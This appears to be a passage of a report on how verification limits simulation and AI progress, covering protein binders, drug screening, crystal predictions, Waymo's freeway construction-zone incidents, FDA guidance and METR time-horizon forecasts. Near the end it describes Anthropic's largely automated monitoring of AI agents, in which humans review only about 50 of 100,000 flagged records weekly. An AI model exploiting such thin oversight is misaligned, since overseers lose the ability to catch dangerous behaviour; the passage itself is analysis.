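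*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports recent laboratory results for two targets. PD-L1 is a protein that some cancers use to suppress immune attacks, and IFNAR2 is part of a receptor for interferon, an immune signal. The last column gives the range of true hit rates that would be plausible with so few tests:

| Target | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Hit rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
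| PD-L1 | 35 | 29 | 83% | 66–93% |
| IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 | 44% | 14–79% |

The nine IFNAR2 designs were those the laboratory could produce in sufficient quantity, so the hit rate among all designs may be lower. Still, the hit rate is a large improvement on 2022, when Longxing Cao and colleagues tested tens of thousands of designs per target in *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* and only a small fraction bound.

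With hit rates like these, a laboratory needs to make only a few dozen proteins to find several that bind. But the tests measure only binding, and a protein that attaches firmly to PD-L1 can still break down in the blood, provoke an immune reaction or fail to shrink a tumour.

### Screening a million candidates

A simulator with a low error rate can still pass mostly bad candidates if good ones are rare. Suppose a company has a million compounds, of which 100 are active, meaning they have the effect the company wants. A simulator finds 90% of the active compounds but also wrongly passes 1% of the inactive ones. It therefore passes 90 active compounds and about 10,000 of the 999,900 inactive ones.

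In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is active, and the simulator passes a share *s* of the active ones and a share *f* of the inactive ones, the share of passed candidates that are really active is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows what happens as the simulator improves:

| Inactive compounds wrongly passed | Active candidates | Inactive candidates | Laboratory tests per active compound found |
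|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 100 | 999,900 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 112 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 2.1 |
| 0.0005% | 90 | about 5 | 1.06 |

Even the worst of these simulators removes 99% of the laboratory work. But if a company skipped the laboratory and picked one of the simulator's candidates at random, the compound would be inactive 99% of the time. If the simulator wrongly passed only 0.01% of inactive compounds, 190 compounds would be left to test. By comparison, finding all 100 active compounds instead of 90 would add ten.

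To rely on the simulator alone and be right about 95% of the time, the company would need the error rate in the last row, where the simulator wrongly passes one inactive compound in 200,000. It would also need evidence that the rate is that low. It could be 95% confident if the simulator passed none of 600,000 compounds that earlier experiments had shown to be inactive. Few companies have that many results for one kind of test, and getting them would mean doing most of the experiments that the simulator was meant to replace. In practice, simulation reduces the number of experiments much more easily than it eliminates them entirely.

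### Predicted crystals

Materials scientists screen on an even larger scale. To predict whether a crystal will be stable, they calculate its energy and compare it with the energy of other compounds that the same elements could form. If a mixture of those compounds would have less energy, the crystal should be unstable. The calculation approximates quantum mechanics and usually assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, in which every atom is in its assigned place.

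GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new stable structures. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued that many were trivial variants of other materials or chemically implausible. Testing all 2.2 million is impractical. The A-Lab, Berkeley's robotic laboratory, did 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World, and at that rate it would need 287 years to run one experiment per structure.

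A recent experiment gives a better idea of how often such predictions are right. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and used X-rays to find out what had formed:

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
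| The predicted structure | 6 |
| A slightly less stable structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A solid in which some elements had mixed at random | 11 |
| Several different materials | 11 |
| Something the researchers couldn't identify | 4 |

The databases were therefore right, or nearly right, about eight of the 34. Of those eight, other chemists had already made three, two more were closely related to earlier reports, and only three were entirely new.

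Disorder was a common reason for failure. The databases list energies calculated for ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder, and a sample that cools quickly can stay disordered. The calculated energies are also uncertain. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

Sometimes even the experiment couldn't settle the question. In two samples, the predicted structure differed from the disordered alternative only in how the iron and cobalt atoms were arranged. These elements scatter X-rays almost identically, so both structures fitted the data equally well. A third sample had a similar problem.

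Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for a better filter. Eleven of the compounds were stable in one particular database, were unlikely to be disordered according to a learned model, and had structures that wouldn't break apart from their own vibrations. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Using this filter would raise the success rate from 24% to 73% without new energy calculations of the kind the databases use. But the researchers found the filter by looking at these same results, so it needs a test on new compounds.

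Success also depends heavily on the kind of material. In earlier work that they describe, one team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a single family that chemists understand well. Another tried 15 predicted sulphides and selenides and made none. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a score for how easily a laboratory could make each compound, and made 7 of 16. But according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Prein and colleagues themselves say that six of the seven had already appeared in the literature.

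### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab's results depend on what counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues considered none of the 41 compounds its developers first reported to be new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and that most of the rest were also known.

The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later published *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that was in the software's training data and re-examined the X-ray data for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They also said they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

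Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. They can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Making 36 of 57 targets is a good result if the aim is to show that robots can follow a recipe and produce roughly the intended powder, but the number of new materials may be zero. An agent trained on Szymanski and colleagues' criterion would get little training in finding new materials.

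### How cells respond to genetic changes

Cells are harder to simulate because nobody knows all the laws that govern them. In a perturbation experiment, researchers switch a gene off or make it more active, then measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. A reliable simulator of these experiments could help drug developers choose which gene a drug should affect. Several groups have tried to build one by training large models on data from individual cells.

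Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* and found that none beat deliberately simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, a study from the drug company Pfizer.

*Systema* helps explain how a simple method can do so well. One of its baselines predicts the average gene activity across all perturbed cells, whichever new gene researchers change. The other, used for pairs of genes, averages the results of changing each gene alone. If a gene's activity is 16 after researchers change gene A and 12 after they change gene B, this baseline predicts 14 for changing both. On ten datasets, these baselines did about as well as established models.

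Predicting the average works because many perturbations have similar effects, such as putting the cell under stress. A model can therefore score well without learning much about any particular gene. This is a serious problem for screening, because a method that makes the same prediction for every gene can't identify the best one, however accurate it is on average.

The results don't rule out useful models, since they date from 2025 and depend on how researchers measure accuracy. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that the large models do better on some measures in newer tests, and concludes that "the jury is still out". For now, a drug company would still have to do the experiment before acting on a prediction.

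### Robots that practise in simulation

Robots obey well-known physical laws, but some of the inputs a simulator needs are hard to measure. Flight is one of the easier cases to simulate. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone mostly in simulation. They also flew the real drone, measured how its behaviour differed from the simulator's predictions and corrected the simulator. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

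Handling objects is harder to simulate, because whether a finger slips depends on small details of the surfaces. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation. The researchers couldn't measure every property exactly, so they varied quantities such as friction and the size of the cube over ranges that probably included the real values. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns and 20% when it took 26.

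A longer task gives small errors in the simulation more chances to matter. If a robot has a 97% chance of completing each step, it finishes 15 steps 63% of the time and 26 steps 45% of the time. The hand's success rate fell faster than that. Simulators and robots have improved since 2019, but finding out how often a robot drops things still requires running the real machine and counting the drops.

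### Waymo's simulated and real miles

Engineers understand the physics of driving well, but they have to learn from data how other people behave. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies heavily on simulation. Its simplest method replays a recorded drive with new software in control. But if the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it won't react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore recommends simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds.

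Waymo (2026) also describes a learned simulator that generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect in situations its fleet has never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, and can also rearrange the street and its traffic. The simulator is especially useful for dangerous events, which are too rare to wait for and too risky to stage.

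Waymo runs billions of simulated miles, but according to Waymo, there is no substitute for real driving without a person in the car. Real miles provide the ground truth about crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million of them:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

By Waymo's own calculations, its driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. An independent study also found a large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry research group IIHS, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28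 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

Learning about the rarest events takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software has also changed along the way. Crashes from several years ago may reveal little about the current version.

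### The construction closures

Waymo's safety record on city streets also provides little evidence about its safety on freeways. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, and it began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

Within months, in April 2026, Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs and into freeway construction zones six times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones that closed a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall report attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

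Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the company would update the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, Sataua reports. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

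California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a state spokesperson as saying the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed, so the incidents involving closures wouldn't appear in its crash statistics.

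By this time, Waymo had been working on the problem for months. It usually retrains its models and tests them in simulation before release. If it did so here, the simulated closures must have differed in some important way from the real ones, or the criteria for passing the tests must have been too lenient. The simulator can certainly produce traffic cones, but it is hard to know which arrangements of cones, signs and workers will confuse the software, and engineers often find out only when a real car makes a mistake.

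### What the FDA accepts in place of physical tests

California's restriction will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out in more detail when a simulation can count as evidence. In its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, the agency asks companies to state exactly which question they will use the model to answer, then assess the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

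Suppose a company makes a stent, a metal tube that holds an artery open, in ten sizes. If it uses a simulation to choose the size most likely to break and then tests that size in a laboratory, modest evidence that the simulation is accurate may be enough. If it wants the simulation to replace the laboratory test altogether, it needs much stronger evidence, because a broken stent can kill. The guidance covers models based on physical laws or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning models.

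Simulation has already replaced some animal tests. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova for testing systems that adjust insulin automatically. Developers could use it instead of animals before starting a human trial. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev et al., 2009) describes the simulator, which contained 300 virtual patients. It met most of the conditions for trust because researchers understood how insulin affects blood sugar, had measured this effect in many people and could compare the simulator's predictions with later trials.

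Simulation can also replace some small human studies. One drug may slow the breakdown of another and raise its level in the blood. A company can measure this effect for a drug that causes it strongly, then use a model of the body to estimate it for weaker ones. The FDA has accepted such estimates for the dosing instructions of several drugs, including the cancer drug ibrutinib. The estimates are credible because they fall between cases that researchers have measured.

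The FDA has also become more willing to do without animal tests. A 2022 US law clarified that drug companies may use other methods, including computer models, to support the start of human trials. In April 2025, the FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* set a goal of making animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibodies. Many of the proposed replacements are still physical experiments, such as tests on human cells or lab-grown miniature organs.

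For learned models, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on using AI to support decisions about drugs. The agency also asks companies to define what the model is for, assess the risk and gather evidence in proportion to that risk. None of these documents allows simulated patients to replace the main trials that test whether a new drug works.

Paul and colleagues estimate that laboratory and animal safety tests take one of the 13.5 years needed to develop a drug, so replacing all of them with simulation would save only one year. Simulation could save more time by identifying drugs that would later fail, but only if it predicted their effects in people better than animal tests do.

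## What verification limits imply for forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasts of how soon agents will be useful rely on their results on tasks that a computer can score. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The trend in time horizons is a good guide to agents' usefulness if they do equally well at work that computers can't score. If they do worse at that work, forecasts based on the trend will predict useful agents too early.

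### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores most of the attempts, and people check those that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

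*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The best recent models have a horizon of about one working week, and that horizon is doubling every 3.6months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The speed-up surprised even close observers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too cautious (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

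An agent with a horizon of a week may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Someone who can't check the result may care most about the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The estimates are also uncertain for long tasks. For the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the date at which models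 reach a given horizon by only about four months.

Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. This is mildly reassuring for forecasts, though nobody has many tasks that take people months with which to test it.

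### From scored tasks to useful work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company, so the time METR lists for a task is closer to what a new hire would need than an experienced employee. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. In a small test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of 18 software tasks, but none of its changes was ready to merge. In a later METR study, maintainers judged roughly half of the passing changes good enough to merge.

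*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November 2026. Two of these tasks, designing new tests for AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments, depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

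In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own work. His measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The lengths implied by the models' benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These comparisons are rough, because Naam estimates the lengths from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's measurements. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, which would make the models look worse.

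A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor is right and both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work trails the benchmark by 18 months, which is a fairly short delay. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the delay will get longer every year. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but the growth rate on real work matters more to a forecast than the present gap.

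### Why AI research might speed itself up

The gap matters most in AI research, because agents that did this research well could make better agents for everything else. Computers can verify much of the work, such as by timing a program that an agent has tried to make faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The pilot used a single task with an unusually clear score, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

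In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's argument for rapid acceleration. If AI systems do all the research and a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many of them, the time to the next doubling depends on how much more research it takes. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, twice as many AI researchers finish it in three quarters of the time, so successive doublings might take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes three times as much research as the last, they might take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

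*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes such an acceleration. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought it about as likely as not that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors consider this point reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

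Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI multiplies the speed of progress by 1.7.

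The assessment has two large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Verifier's law predicts faster gains on those tasks, and such gains don't show that judgement is improving at the same rate. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold.

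Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways. Extrapolating research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating AI researchers' reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. If research taste trailed measurable skills by the 18 months calculated above, the July date would move to about January 2029. That is still soon, so someone who expects humans to keep doing AI research for decades needs a stronger argument than the gap in today's data.

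### Limits on computing power and judgement

One possible argument is that experiments on AI need chips. A computer can check the results, but a training run can take weeks, and a company can run only a limited number at once. Even a million AI researchers could not test their ideas if they had no chips to spare for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when replacement is impossible and rises as it gets easier. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from data on four AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the newest models. The data were too limited to choose between the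 two results.

Suppose labour and computing power initially matter equally, the number of chips stays fixed and progress is proportional to research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, making labour *L* times as productive multiplies progress by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*L*)

This has the same form as the formula for the ten-hour task. The corresponding results for other elasticities are:

| Elasticity | Most that extra labour could speed up progress | Rise in labour needed for a 1.7-fold speed-up |
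|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | Impossible |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No limit | 2.9 times |

If the 1.7-fold estimate is right, the first two rows are wrong, but the estimate fits a limit of 2 as well as it fits no limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views but not a shortage of computing power later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Companies also keep buying chips, which raises any limit.

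Researchers who are better at choosing which ideas to test can make more progress with the same chips. If a company can test 1,000 ideas a month and one in 20 works, it finds 50 improvements. If its researchers pick ideas twice as well, it finds 100. Agents are getting better at some of these choices. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project, and designing the tests that METR's staff rejected, which AI did, is closer to choosing a project.

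People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its agents are uneven even at narrower work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Computers can test inference code, so this weakness probably has more to do with ability than with verification.

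### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to track how much AI is doing to build its own successors.

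IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company arrived at the figure:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, messages and documents.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model rated each on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

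More than 90% of the work was rated at or above the level at which AI collaborates, and none was rated fully autonomous. The raters were copies of the system they rated, so they may miss the same errors it does. The description doesn't include a comparison of their ratings with people's.

A threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose Claude went from doing 45% of each task to doing 55%, and that doing more than half counts as leading. The share of work it led would jump from zero to 100%. If the odds of Claude leading a task kept rising as they did from February to August, the share it actually leads would pass 90% by February 2027. But agents probably first took over the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, so the rest may take longer. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the same ratings and get late 2027 as the date for a superhuman AI researcher.

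The 26% of tasks that Claude leads can't alone explain a doubling in the pace of research. If those tasks took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together, where human attention can still be the limit.

Anthropic automates nearly all its supervision of AI agents. IT之家 reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This monitoring is meant to detect dangerous behaviour, not to establish whether the agents' research is right, but it shows that a company can give agents much more work without a proportional increase in human review, if it accepts the risk.

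### Why company profits have hardly changed

Outside the AI industry, by contrast, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August.

The economist Charles Jones offers a reason to expect modest effects. He models production as a chain of tasks in which the weak links hold back the rest. Continuing to strengthen one link therefore helps less and less. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy become free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Total output therefore rises by about 2% when *s* is 2%, and doubles when *s* is half. The weak links may be tasks that need human verification, but they could equally be construction, childcare or planning permission.

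Several other explanations also fit the survey:

- Agents can be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. A company will pay that for valuable research but not for ordinary bookkeeping.
- Agents need access to a company's records, permission to change them and connections to old software. An agent that can't open the customer database is useless for many tasks, however easy its work is to check.
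- Companies may have to reorganise first, as factories did with electricity. If an agent prepares an invoice in a minute but the finance team pays invoices once a month, nothing moves faster.
- Competition can pass the savings on to customers, so productivity rises without any effect on profit.

The survey question is also crude, because a company that doubles its gain from AI still counts once. But the need for verification alone can't easily explain why the share of companies reporting a benefit stayed flat. Agents became much better at freelance projects over the same period, and some office work takes seconds to check, so we would expect at least a few more companies to report a benefit. Slow reorganisation is a more plausible explanation for the delay. Checking is part of that reorganisation, since companies have to decide who reviews agents' work and who is liable for mistakes.

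Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If verification is the main limit, gains should appear first in easily checked work, even at companies that haven't reorganised. If the need to reorganise is the main limit, companies that have redesigned their work should gain more than others, including on hard-to-check tasks. If cost is the main limit, use should rise soon after prices fall.

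### A projection for three kinds of task

The effect of verification on a forecast depends on the mix of work. Consider three tasks that each take eight hours to produce, and suppose agents make production 20 times faster. A computer checks the first in six minutes, a person checks the second in two hours and an experiment tests the third in 40 hours:

| How people verify it | Hours before | Hours after | Gain |
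|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 8.1 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| By a person | 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| By experiment | 48 | 40.4 | 1.2 |

Suppose a project consists of such tasks, one after another. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of the original time that go on the three kinds, the overall gain is

*G* = 1 / (*a*/16.2 + *b*/4.2 + *c*/1.2)

| By computer | By a person | By experiment | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
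| 100% | 0% | 0% | 16.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 10.3 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.0 |

The same agents speed up one project 16-fold and another only twofold. A forecaster who generalized from the first row alone would be wrong about most of the others, even if they knew exactly how capable the agents were.

The fourth row can also show which improvements would help most:

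| Change | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Agents produce work 40 times faster instead of 20 | 3.7 |
| Computers take over half of the work that people check | 4.0 |
| People check in half the time | 4.0 |
| Experiments take half the time | 4.9 |

Shortening the experiments helps most because they take up more than half of the time remaining after the speed-up, even though they made up only a fifth of the original work.

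These figures assume that every project needs all three kinds of work in fixed proportions. But people can often do more of whatever work has become cheap, and the formula leaves out the value this creates. For example, a company might write software for jobs that used to be too small to justify it, and a laboratory might simulate a thousand designs to find one worth testing.
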